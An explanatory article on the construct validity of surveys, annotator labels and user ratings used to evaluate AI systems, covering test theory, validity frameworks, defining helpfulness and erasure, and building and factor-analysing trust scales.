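# Construct validity of surveys, annotator labels and user ratings in the evaluation of AI systems

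## What human ratings of AI systems are meant to measure

Developers and researchers often score an AI system by asking people about it. Users fill in questionnaires, hired workers grade or compare the system's outputs, and users report whether it helped them. Evaluators turn these answers into scores with names such as "helpfulness" or "trust". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality it is named after. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have argued since the 1950s about what would show that an anxiety test measures anxiety. Writers on AI evaluation have since adopted the term and drawn on that debate.

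### One assistant, three kinds of judgement

A hypothetical chat assistant helps people with household paperwork, such as tax returns, insurance claims and letters to a landlord. Its developer collects judgements of it in three ways. Five hundred users answer a questionnaire on trust, rating from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements such as "I would send a letter the assistant drafted without checking it". Paid annotators follow written guidelines to label two thousand of the assistant's answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. After a session, users can fill in a short form on how useful the assistant was and how many minutes it saved them.

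Trust, helpfulness and usefulness are constructs, qualities that evaluators cannot observe directly and have to infer. *Rating the Raters* (2026), a paper on language models as annotators, gives the helpfulness of a large language model and the hatefulness of a social media comment as examples. An indicator is an observation that evaluators take as a sign of the construct, such as a user's answer to one statement about trust. A scale is a set of such statements whose answers combine into one score. The instrument is the whole procedure: the questions, the guidelines, the raters (users or annotators) and the rule that turns answers into a score. A developer that replaces its annotators therefore changes the instrument, even if the guidelines stay the same.

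Inferring a construct from an indicator relies on two assumptions, either of which can be wrong. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates them with socioeconomic status. An analyst who uses income as a stand-in for status assumes that the two rise and fall together and that the recorded income is correct. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system could misstate income because it totalled a claimant's pay over a rolling month, so pay cheques from 30 March and 29 April could fall in the same month and look like a doubled salary. "Minutes saved" depends on the same two assumptions. Time may not be what makes the assistant useful to someone who mainly wanted reassurance about a claim, and the user's estimate of the minutes may be wrong.

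### Why evaluators ask people at all

A program could check some of the assistant's work, such as a filing deadline, which is either right or wrong, but there is no answer key for most of a letter to a landlord. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotation is normally like this, because nobody would need annotators if the true answer were available for every item. Sometimes there is no fact to look up even in principle. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, from the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, gives the funniness of a joke and the beauty of a song as examples.

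Satisfaction and trust exist only in users, so no panel of experts can settle whether a particular user trusts the assistant. Harvey and colleagues therefore conclude that when a task is meant to collect human preferences, a label produced by an AI model does not measure them, whatever its content, because it did not come from a person.

Raters play two roles. An annotator who labels helpfulness is measuring something outside herself, so another competent annotator could take her place. A user who reports trust is describing a state that only she can observe. Reports of usefulness involve both roles, since only the user knows whether she felt helped, but she can be wrong about how many minutes she saved. An annotator's label also partly reflects the annotator. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats every label as the joint product of the property of interest and the cognitive, contextual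 and social factors that shape how a rater expresses it.

### A reliable score can still be wrong

Classical test theory, the usual statistical starting point, splits every score in two:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, say one annotator's label for one answer. T, the "true score", is the average that the same procedure would give that answer over endless repetitions. E is whatever is left over on this occasion, and it averages zero. Because E is unrelated to T, their variances add up, and reliability is the share that belongs to T:

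reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Suppose the helpfulness labels have a variance of 1.25 across the two thousand answers, and 1.00 of that would come back if the developer ran the whole exercise again. Reliability is then 0.80. (In practice evaluators estimate the figure from repeated ratings, with one of several coefficients.)

The name "true score" is misleading, because T is only the value on which the procedure settles, and that value may be wrong. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog gives the example of a bathroom scale that reads five pounds heavy every morning. Its readings are perfectly consistent but all wrong. Averaging a week of them would reduce random variation but leave the five-pound error. A constant error like this does little harm to comparisons, since it adds the same amount to everyone's reading. In the blog's other example, the error is more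 serious because someone uses the scale to measure height. The readings would be repeatable and would even correlate with height, since taller people weigh more on average, but they would still be measurements of weight.

Ratings can hide an error of that sort. If annotators consistently prefer long answers, that preference is part of T, not E. For example, T might consist of two uncorrelated parts, one from helpfulness and one from length, each with a variance of 0.50. Reliability would still be 0.80, but helpfulness would account for only 0.50 of the total variance of 1.25 in labels, or 40 per cent. Averaging over more annotators with the same preference would shrink E and push reliability towards 1, but helpfulness would still account for no more than half of the variance.

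Low reliability limits how strongly labels can correlate with helpfulness. If E is pure noise, the correlation between the labels and helpfulness equals the correlation between T and helpfulness times the square root of the reliability. Labels with a reliability of 0.64 therefore cannot correlate with helpfulness above 0.80, however good the guidelines are.

Errors can also be systematic. Jacobs and Wallach cite a finding that men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but men do it more often and by more. An analyst who assumes that these errors cancel out will get both the heights and the gap between the sexes wrong. Similarly, a user who is grateful for free help may add ten minutes to every estimate of time saved.

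Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers, object to treating agreement among annotators as proof of quality. Annotators can agree because they share a misreading. Several of the interviewees knew this, but teams still sought high agreement because outsiders would otherwise doubt the data.

### What it takes for a measure to be valid

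The old way to validate a test was to correlate its scores with an outcome. An employer could justify a block-stacking test, for example, by showing that its scores predicted performance on the job. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed the harder case, in which no available outcome is good enough to serve as the standard. Both had served on the American Psychological Association committee that introduced the term "construct validity". They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a theory, a "nomological network" of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some points, to things one can observe. If scores behave as the network predicts, that supports interpreting them as a measure of the construct.

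Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation alone could mean the test measures academic aspiration. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They hardly correlate with social class or vocational aim, as they should if the test measured aspiration, so the evidence favors the anxiety interpretation.

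In such a network for trust in the paperwork assistant, users with high scores should check fewer drafts before sending them. Scores should drop after the assistant makes an obvious mistake on a claim, and should have little relation to typing speed. A failed prediction does not show whether the questionnaire, the other measure or the theory of trust is at fault. The results will also persuade only people who accept the network. A developer who takes trust to mean willingness to rely on a draft, and a critic who takes it to mean belief in the developer's good faith, will draw different conclusions from the same correlations.

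Cronbach and Meehl expected measures to become more trustworthy than the human judgements originally used to validate them. People first checked thermometers against the sense of touch, but no longer use touch to correct them. Psychologists first accepted Binet's intelligence test because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgements, and later came to trust the test more than the teachers. When evaluators check cheap annotator labels against expert opinion, the expert opinion is also a measurement and may be wrong.

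In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added the requirement that a measure must differ from measures of other constructs, as well as agree with measures of the same one. They proposed testing this by measuring several traits with several methods each. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. A developer who borrows a well-known trust questionnaire therefore can't assume that anyone has validated it.

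Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity is a property of how people interpret and use scores, rather than of the test itself. The principle applies to questionnaires and ratings as much as to exams. The same helpfulness labels might be good evidence that annotators prefer the assistant's new version but poor evidence that the new version gets anyone's claim paid. Validity is also a matter of degree, and new findings can raise or lower it (Messick, 1990, *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*).

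Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected the unified view of validity. On their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes then don't determine validity, and research should study how the attribute produces the score. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, add that the unified view conflates three questions: whether a test measures the attribute, what evidence there is that it does, and whether anyone should use it. Good intentions cannot make up for bad measurement, or good measurement for bad intentions. For example, whether a thermometer measures temperature is a different kind of question from whether it is right to hire people by IQ.

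The causal demand is at least easy to state for the trust questionnaire, since trust is plausibly a state of mind that affects the user's answers. It is harder to meet for helpfulness. Borsboom and Wijsen concede that many educational tests measure a composite with no single entity behind it, and a helpfulness label seems to be a similar composite of correctness, completeness and tone. On a strict reading of their definition, the developer should measure those parts separately. Messick's approach allows the developer to measure the composite, provided that evidence supports what the developer says about it.

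The two camps would call for many of the same studies. Messick ranks direct probes of how people arrive at their responses as possibly the most illuminating evidence, and also recommends experiments that ought to change the scores. So the developer could plant errors in a sample of the assistant's answers and see whether the helpfulness labels fall. If they don't, neither camp has any reason to trust the labels. The camps disagree mainly about consequences, but less than the polemics suggest, because Messick separates harm caused by faulty measurement, which validation has to investigate, from harm that follows from accurate scores, which is a problem of social policy.

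### The kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach brought the psychologists' list of validity evidence into the study of computational systems, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, adopts it from them. The labels below are better read as kinds of evidence for one claim, as Messick insisted, than as separate kinds of validity.

| Kind | What it means | For the paperwork assistant |
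|---|---|---|
| Face | The scores look plausible | Letters with a label of 5 strike a reader as helpful |
| Content | The instrument covers every relevant part of the construct | The helpfulness guidelines deal with completeness and clarity as well as correctness |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same construct | Users who score high on this trust questionnaire score high on another one |
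| Discriminant | Scores stay apart from measures of different constructs | Trust scores do more than repeat how much users like the assistant's tone |
| Criterion | Scores predict an outcome that matters | Reports of time saved match the times on a stopwatch |
| Consequential | Using the scores has acceptable effects | Training the assistant on the labels yields better letters, and not just longer ones |

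Checks of validity differ a good deal in strength. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) calls face validity a very weak requirement, in that failing it rules a measure out but passing it is almost no evidence that the measure is valid. Yet it is the check people actually run. Of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed, eight informally looked over a subset of labels without publishing the result, and none reported a test of discriminant validity. Such tests can reveal problems. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of widely used language-understanding benchmarks in which a model could predict which annotator had written an example, a sign that the data carried information about the annotators as well as the task.

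Criterion evidence is concurrent when the score and the outcome date from the same time, and predictive when the outcome comes later. The strength of this evidence depends on the choice of outcome. In another study that Harvey and colleagues cite, annotators labelled fleeting emotions in videos of faces, while practitioners judged the labels by whether a model could use them to tell if a person was generally sad. Even if the model could do so, that would not have shown that the labels captured fleeting emotions.

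### Two ways to miss the construct

Messick divides the threats to construct validity into two kinds, which can both affect the same instrument. Construct underrepresentation means that the instrument leaves out part of the construct. For example, a trust questionnaire that covers only the accuracy of an assistant's drafts does not measure whether users would let the assistant see their bank statements. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores, as the annotators' preference for length did above. The standard example from exams is a science test written in such difficult prose that poor readers fail it however much science they know.

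Whether a quality is irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined. Messick notes that skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American teaching standards call "mathematical power". Similarly, politeness in a letter to a landlord is irrelevant if annotators are labelling correctness, but arguably relevant if they are labelling helpfulness.

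Once a construct is firmly defined, it is sometimes possible to set bounds on how much of a measure's variance reflects something else. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40 squared, or 16 per cent, of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that draws on creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is 36 per cent, which puts that share between 36 and 84 per cent. The developer could run the first calculation on helpfulness labels and answer length, but it would hold only if length had no rightful part in helpfulness, which is not obvious for an insurance claim that needs a dozen facts.

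## Defining the quality before collecting any judgements

Whether length should count towards helpfulness depends on how the developer defines helpfulness. Defining it after the labels come in is too late, because the annotators will already have applied their own definitions. Social scientists have long had the same problem with words like "democracy" and "ideology". Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, advised political scientists to separate disputes about concepts from questions of measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted Adcock and Collier's framework to AI in a position paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*.

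### From a broad idea to a count

The framework has four levels. A background concept is everything that people might mean by a word. A systematized concept is one explicit definition, chosen from those meanings, that also names the observable things to look for. Measurement instruments put the definition into practice, and measurements are the scores they produce. Evaluators move from one level to the next by systematization (narrowing the idea to a definition), operationalization (building the instruments) and application (using them on data). They then check whether the scores are valid, a process called interrogation, and may revise the instruments or the definition as a result.

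Wallach and colleagues consider how to measure the amount of text a language model produces that demeans social groups. At first, the concept covers every social group and every idea of what demeans one. The evaluators might limit it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a published definition of demeaning text as text that has dehumanizing or offensive associations, or that otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too loose for counting instances, so they look in sociolinguistics and social psychology for the forms such language takes. They find patterns such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, or advocating animal-like treatment of its members.

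Each pattern then gets an indicator, a whole number recording how often the pattern occurs in one output. If n₁ is the count for the first pattern, n₂ for the second and so on up to K patterns, the score for the output is

D = n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K

A reply that compares women to animals twice and to objects once scores 3, and the scores of many replies are added to give a total for the set. This additive rule is part of the definition, so people can dispute it too. Under the rule, a comparison with vermin counts the same as a comparison with furniture, and a long reply can score higher than a short one because it has room for more comparisons.

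The evaluators wait until this point to decide how to obtain the counts. Sociolinguists are good at identifying linguistic patterns, members of the three groups know from experience how such remarks work, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. The guidelines have to define every pattern, with examples, counterexamples and notes on how it might look in different contexts, and pilot studies should reveal anything ambiguous. The evaluators must also choose which outputs to score, because a sample of recipes would contain almost no demeaning text even if the system often produced it when writing about people.

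Interrogation can reveal faults in the definition or in the instrument. A colleague might notice that the patterns leave out common slurs. People with disabilities might object that the list also omits calling them "inspirational", which Wallach and colleagues say came up in their own work in industry. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) counts such glorifying praise as a form of demeaning language. Both omissions are faults in the definition, which annotator training cannot fix. A bug that drops one pattern from the sum is a fault in the instrument and does not affect the definition. Separating the two kinds of fault lets people who cannot audit the scoring code still point out that the list of patterns is wrong.

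According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, define stereotypes only in general terms. The crowdworkers who helped build them therefore had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

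### Three meanings of "helpful"

The same thing happens when the paperwork assistant's developer asks annotators to label answers for helpfulness without defining it. Suppose a user writes that her insurer has refused to pay for a burst pipe and that she has been crying about it all day. A helpful answer might inform her, comfort her or tell her what to do next.

| Meaning of "helpful" | Signs to look for | Question for the rater |
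|---|---|---|
| Informative | Correct facts about the policy, the refusal and the right to appeal | Which facts does she need, and which of them are missing or wrong? |
| Emotionally supportive | Recognition of her distress, with no blame or dismissal | Does the answer acknowledge how she feels? |
| Actionable | Specific steps, in order, with deadlines | Could she take the next step using only this answer? |

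A long explanation of the policy's exclusions would score well on the first question and badly on the other two. A kind reply with no advice would score well only on the second. If the developer asks annotators to rate "helpfulness from 1 to 5", each label depends partly on which question the annotator had in mind.

The choice of meaning also affects who can judge the answer. Checking the facts requires someone who knows insurance. An annotator can judge whether the answer acknowledges distress, but only the user knows whether it comforted her. For the third meaning, the developer could give the answer to someone and see whether they manage to file an appeal.

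Published evaluations already define helpfulness differently. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support systems, defines it as practical, actionable advice and has raters score empathy separately. *VIBE-Bench* (2026) reserves its top helpfulness score for answers that combine emotional validation with clear guidance. A curt list of excellent steps could therefore get 5 for helpfulness in *MindTailor* but not in *VIBE-Bench*, so comparing the two sets of scores would be a mistake even though they share a name. *VIBE-Bench* also tells raters not to give a high score just because an answer is long.

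Users sometimes don't notice the quality an evaluator cares about. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), trained annotators marked particular behaviours in emotional-support answers, including endorsement of the user's position. Lay raters' helpfulness scores did not reflect those differences. When asked to look for endorsement directly, a majority of lay raters found only 60 per cent of the instances that both experts had marked, though they correctly left 86 per cent of the cases without it unmarked. An answer that agrees with a user that her insurer is a crook might well feel helpful to her. A developer who thinks such agreement makes an answer worse is unlikely to detect it by asking users about helpfulness.

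Researchers on search engines have had this problem for decades. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, call defining the construct the hardest and most important part of assessing validity, and complain that their field has barely examined "utility" and "satisfaction". Their test of a definition is whether an independent researcher could apply it consistently. They also advise starting with examples of bad results, since people often find it easier to say what is wrong with an answer than to describe a good one. The developer might begin with an answer that gives the wrong appeal deadline in a warm tone, and ask whether it deserves a 1 or a 3. (Whether facts, comfort and next steps are signs of one underlying quality or ingredients that jointly make it up matters later, when someone wants to combine them.)

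### Trying out a definition on other people

A definition can be precise and still miss what people care about. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) tested a definition of "erasure" before anyone built an instrument from it. Erasure is roughly the failure to recognize that a social group exists or differs from others. Corvi and colleagues had defined it as speech that disempowers groups by making a social hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is. They listed twelve patterns of such speech. Half treat groups' needs and experiences as equal when they are not ("No exceptions for [social group]!"), and the other half blur or deny the groups themselves ("There's no such thing as [social group]").

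Nguyen and colleagues ran six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 participants. They withheld their definition of erasure at first. Participants described their own experiences and proposed definitions, then sorted sample sentences into erasure, harmful but not erasure, and not harmful. After that, they saw the taxonomy and finally discussed longer scenarios involving AI systems.

Participants accepted the core of the definition, that erasure disempowers groups and entrenches harmful hierarchies. Many of their own examples fitted the listed patterns. For example, one participant had said he was Taiwanese and been told he was Chinese. Participants gave no examples of some other patterns, such as threatening to exclude a group, but agreed that these were erasure once they saw them on the list.

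They disputed the boundaries of erasure. Many labelled "No one has held a white man back" as harmful but not erasure, because they doubted that a dominant group could be the target. Some wanted to know who was speaking, which is hard to answer when the speaker is a chatbot. They also objected to counting all exclusion as erasure. They accepted "This event is limited to women only" as a description of an event, but they considered an announcement that told trans women to make their own spaces erasure, because it implied that trans women are not women.

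Participants wanted to include some things that were missing altogether, such as failures to credit a culture for what it had created, as when a company sells mahjong as its own invention. Some also wanted to include dismissive labels such as "conspiracy theorist". Nguyen and colleagues treat this as an open question because these labels apply to opinions rather than to marginalized groups. The gap that most complicates designing a score concerned patterns across outputs. If a system always writes love stories about heterosexual couples, no single story is necessarily erasure, but a hundred in a row might be. An instrument that only adds up the offending phrases in each output would give the hundred stories a total of zero.

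The objections from these workshops are stronger evidence than the approval, because participants who saw the taxonomy tended to say that it looked reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues advise facilitators to ask outright what is missing. The group leaned politically liberal and 17 of the 23 were aged 25 to 34, so other groups might draw the boundaries differently. One member of the research team had helped write the original definition, though she took no part in coding the transcripts.

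### How far a claim goes beyond the measurement

Even a good definition does not justify every conclusion. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the evidence needed grows with the distance between what someone measured and what they claim. If an AI system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, fairly little further evidence is needed to claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Much more is needed to claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because that also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking.

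They distinguish claims about things one can measure directly, such as accuracy on a set of textbook questions, from claims about constructs. The evidence required for the paperwork assistant would then depend roughly on what the developer claims. If the developer claims only that similar annotators, under the same guidelines, would give the assistant's answers an average label of 4, it has to show that the sampled answers cover the relevant kinds of paperwork and that the result holds in the intended settings. If it claims that users will win more appeals, it also needs data showing that higher labels predict successful appeals. If it claims that the assistant is helpful, it needs the full set of evidence for a construct, including convergent and discriminant evidence.

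Salaudeen and colleagues make the same argument about GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, which supports a claim about answering such questions. But the benchmark's paper did not show that scores agree with other tests of reasoning, or that they reflect reasoning more than memorized knowledge. Even a high score was therefore poor support for a claim about general reasoning.

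Salaudeen and colleagues differ from Wallach and colleagues over what to do with an imperfect measure. Wallach and colleagues start from the construct and work towards an instrument. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow people to start from an existing score and ask what claim it can support, which is useful when one organization runs the evaluation and another draws the conclusions. They also point out that a score that reliably predicts another may be good enough for that purpose, even if nobody can define the construct behind it.

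The developer could skip defining helpfulness and instead check whether its labels predict some outcome, such as successful appeals or calmer users. It would still have to choose the outcome, and that choice depends on what it thinks the assistant is for.

### Is the definition worth its cost?

One objection that Wallach and colleagues answer is that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work". They reply that this is no longer enough now that AI systems are widely used, and that people already want more standardized evaluation. This shows that people want something better, but not that definitions would provide it. Thomas and colleagues describe a more persuasive case, in which an evaluation that kind of worked gave the wrong answer to an important question. In early rounds of a shared evaluation of web search, several teams tested hyperlink data and concluded that it did not help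 or did harm. Hyperlinks are extremely useful for web search, but the evaluation's tasks and relevance criteria did not represent how people used the web.

Wallach and colleagues argue that people who say they already think about their assumptions should find it easy to write them down, which will let others check them. They say that testing an instrument against labelled data covers only one narrow kind of validity. They answer the objection that evaluating AI isn't social science by pointing out that many AI systems do subjective, human tasks. People without the time or money to consult social scientists can still use the framework, they add, though consulting them is probably wise when the stakes are high. They concede that adoption will take a lot of work, but think that any real improvement would.

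The most serious of these objections is that defining a construct properly is slow and expensive. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) agree in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, and say that evaluators often skip this step for that reason. They had OpenAI's o3 language model draft definitions of hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, either from a single prompt or through a team of AI agents that reviewed literature and simulated an expert panel. One human expert per construct then scored the drafts from 1 to 5, alongside a version that the researchers had extracted from published papers.

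All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric got 1 for clarity, although the AI drafts made finer distinctions than the version from the literature. For empathy, the single-prompt draft got 4 for clarity and the more elaborate AI process got 1. Some of the AI definitions were circular, and one reduced emotional support to a search for phrases like "here for you". Both experts were co-authors, and each spent about 15 hours on the evaluation, so drafts that took little effort to produce still took a long time to check. An AI draft may still be better than a blank page if someone who understands the construct corrects it.

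Another worry is that practitioners won't use elaborate instruments. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who evaluate language-model systems for harms such as stereotyping. No publicly available instrument had more than two users among them. Some interviewees had no time to search for one, and one worked at a company that preferred a short list of test cases, "the 30 cases that should not fail", to a large benchmark. Harvey and colleagues recommend borrowing from pragmatic measurement, an approach from clinical research that aims for instruments people will use. For example, they suggest making instruments easy to adapt and explaining what a score of 0.3 means compared with 0.8.

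But the interviews also give a reason to define the quality first. Seven of the 12 interviewees said they could not use some instruments because the designers had not clearly defined what the instruments measured or tied it to any theory. All 12 had also rejected instruments that were too general for their own system. They wanted a short, adaptable instrument with a clear definition behind it. These people may be unusual, since 73 cold emails produced one interview and people with complaints were probably more willing to talk.

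The remaining objection is that some constructs are contested for good reason, and that fixing one definition excludes people who hold another. Wallach and colleagues answer that every instrument favors some meanings over others, and that an explicit definition at least lets people see which ones it favors. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, offer a compromise by defining erasure through six components that each evaluator has to fill in, including who or what is being erased, what information the output should reflect, and what better output it is being compared with. For example, a summary that leaves out someone's nationality hardly counts as erasing it if the original never mentioned it. Evaluators who fill in the components differently can see exactly where they disagree. The developer could do something similar for helpfulness by requiring evaluators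 to state in every evaluation who needs help, with what task, and compared with what alternative.

These researchers make a strong case that an undefined score is hard to interpret, but they have not measured how much a written definition improves the labels. Nguyen and colleagues built no instrument from their findings, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether their drafts led to better annotations. Hanna Wallach co-authored both studies, the interviews with practitioners and the taxonomy of erasure, so much of this work comes from one circle of researchers.

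How carefully a quality needs to be defined depends on how the judgements will be used. Salaudeen and colleagues would ask for stricter evidence when mistakes could do more harm, so a claim about medical triage needs stronger evidence than a claim about a puzzle game. A paragraph and a few examples may be enough for choosing between two drafts of the assistant's greeting. To advertise that the assistant helps people challenge refused insurance claims, the developer should be able to show what "helps" means and who had a chance to object.

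### Signs that nobody defined the quality

The easiest sign to spot is a criterion consisting of one undefined adjective, such as "Rate how helpful the answer is". A longer phrase may be just as unclear. In *FACES* (2026), another paper on emotional support, the guideline for helpfulness is whether the response "provides practical supportive value", which leaves open whether a comforting answer with no advice would qualify. The annotators also weighed four criteria together when choosing which of two answers they preferred, so we cannot tell from their labels how much helpfulness affected the choice.

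Rating scales can hide the same omission. If the guidelines distinguish a 3 from a 4 only by the words "moderately" and "very", annotators have to decide for themselves what the difference is. Guidelines without borderline cases are also a bad sign, as is a pilot in which annotators interpret the criterion differently.

Other signs appear only when one compares documents. Annotators may be asked in the guidelines which answer people prefer, while the results are published as measures of "helpfulness". Or the definition may fit suspiciously well with what was easy to count, as when an answer is "supportive" whenever it contains the word "sorry".

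## Writing survey items and testing whether they form a scale

After defining trust, the paperwork assistant's developer has to write questions that users can answer. One question is rarely enough, because each answer also depends on the question's wording. Researchers therefore build a scale from several statements, or items. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual steps. Researchers write a pool of items, have experts and trial respondents criticize them, and survey a larger sample. They then look for groups of items with related answers, test the grouping on new data, and check reliability and validity. Many teams have built trust scales for AI in roughly this way, but the scales differ noticeably.

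### From a definition to a pool of items

Boateng and colleagues advise starting with at least twice as many items as the final scale needs, drawn from both existing theory and interviews. The pool should be broader than the researchers' own idea of the construct, because they can remove bad items in later steps but cannot add missing ones.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began its Human-AI Trust Scale with 72 items. Of these, 63 came from questionnaires about trust in machines, robots and other people, and the researchers wrote the other nine after 12 interviews and two focus groups. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) started with 14 items, which covered competence, benevolence (whether the AI seems to act in the user's interest), integrity (whether it seems truthful), social and emotional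 responsiveness, and transparency.

Experts then judge whether each item is relevant and clear. In trial interviews, usually with 5 to 15 people over two or three rounds, respondents explain how they arrived at each answer. These interviews can reveal problems that statistics would not. In the interviews for *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), some people described a neutral opinion but chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4, so the researchers added a verbal label to every point.

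Some items are hard to answer accurately, even for careful readers, because they combine several questions. The Human-AI Trust Scale has respondents rate whether they are suspicious of the AI's "intent, action, or, outputs". A user who thinks a paperwork assistant means well but gets deadlines wrong can't express both views in one rating.

The transparency items that Lai and colleagues wrote have a more serious problem. Someone who doesn't trust AI at all could strongly agree with "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs". The items measure how much people want explanations before they trust AI, but the overall score counts agreement as trust. Lai and colleagues chose this conditional wording after interviewing 68 students and teachers, many of whom wanted sources they could check. When the researchers held the other two parts of the scale constant, people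 with higher transparency scores used AI less often and for fewer purposes.

The developer then gives the surviving items to a larger sample. Boateng and colleagues recommend ten respondents per item, or 200 to 300 people. With 25 candidate items, the developer could use 250 of its 500 users to find a structure and the other 250 to test it.

### Finding which answers go together

Exploratory factor analysis starts from the correlations between items. The analyst assumes that a few unobserved variables, called factors, explain why some answers rise and fall together. In the simplest case, with one factor F and everything on a standard scale, the answer to item i is

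xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

Here λᵢ is the item's loading, which measures how strongly the answer depends on the factor, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. An item with a loading of 0.8 shares 0.8 squared, or 64 per cent, of its variance with the factor. Two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The analyst starts with the correlations in the data and looks for loadings that would produce them.

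Researchers often decide how many factors to keep by using parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than factors from random data would. They then usually drop items that load weakly or load on two factors.

Lai and colleagues ran this analysis on 455 people and found three factors, although they had written items for five parts of trust. Both integrity items and two of the three benevolence items loaded mainly on the same factor as competence. The researchers dropped those four items and called the three factors instrumental, relational and transparency-grounded trust. Chinese users may still see a difference between an AI being capable and being honest, because integrity had little chance of forming its own factor with only two items. Without those items, the final scale has no question about whether the AI is truthful.

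Sun and colleagues surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States, and parallel analysis supported either four or five factors. They chose four, partly because these were easier to interpret. The factors were affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Removing weak and ambiguous items left 54, which they cut to 22, partly by dropping redundant items.

### Testing the structure on new respondents

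Exploratory analysis will find some pattern in almost any data, even if the pattern arose by chance. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers state in advance which items belong to which factor and set the other loadings to zero. They then use fit indices to summarize how closely the correlations implied by this model match those in new respondents' answers. Lai and colleagues tested their three-factor model on 479 new people and compared its fit with that of a model with a single trust factor.

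| Index | What it measures | Usual target | One factor | Three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Improvement over a model in which no items correlate | 0.95 or more | 0.767 | 0.967 |
| SRMR | Typical gap between the actual and predicted correlations | 0.08 or less | 0.092 | 0.040 |
| RMSEA | Misfit, adjusted for the complexity of the model | 0.06 or less | 0.179 | 0.071 |

Three factors fit clearly better than one here, though the RMSEA still misses the usual target. Researchers choose among several conventional targets. Sun and colleagues set looser limits of 0.90 for the CFI and 0.07 for the RMSEA, although their four-factor model would also have met the stricter ones, with a CFI of 0.956 and an RMSEA of 0.055 in a new sample of 1,426.

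Good fit supports the grouping of the items but not the names of the factors. If Lai and colleagues had called their third factor "demand for explanations" instead of "transparency-grounded trust", every number in the table would be the same.

A confirmatory test can also show that an established scale lacks the structure its designers assumed. The most widely used trust questionnaire in research on AI is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has seven positive items, such as "I am confident in the system", and five negative ones, such as "The system is deceptive". Its designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because ratings of the two correlated at about −0.95. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 1,485 Americans, who watched videos of a chatbot and a self-driving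 car behaving well or badly. A single factor fitted poorly (CFI 0.887, RMSEA 0.157). Separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better (CFI 0.952, RMSEA 0.103), and the researchers recommend reporting two scores. However, an RMSEA of 0.103 is still poor, so even the two-factor model doesn't describe the answers well.

### What Cronbach's alpha leaves out

Cronbach's alpha is the figure that researchers most often quote in defense of a scale. It estimates reliability from how strongly the items correlate with one another. In its standardized form, for k items with an average correlation of r,

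α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Three items that correlate at 0.6 on average have an alpha of 1.8 / 2.2, or about 0.82. Many researchers treat an alpha above 0.7 as acceptable.

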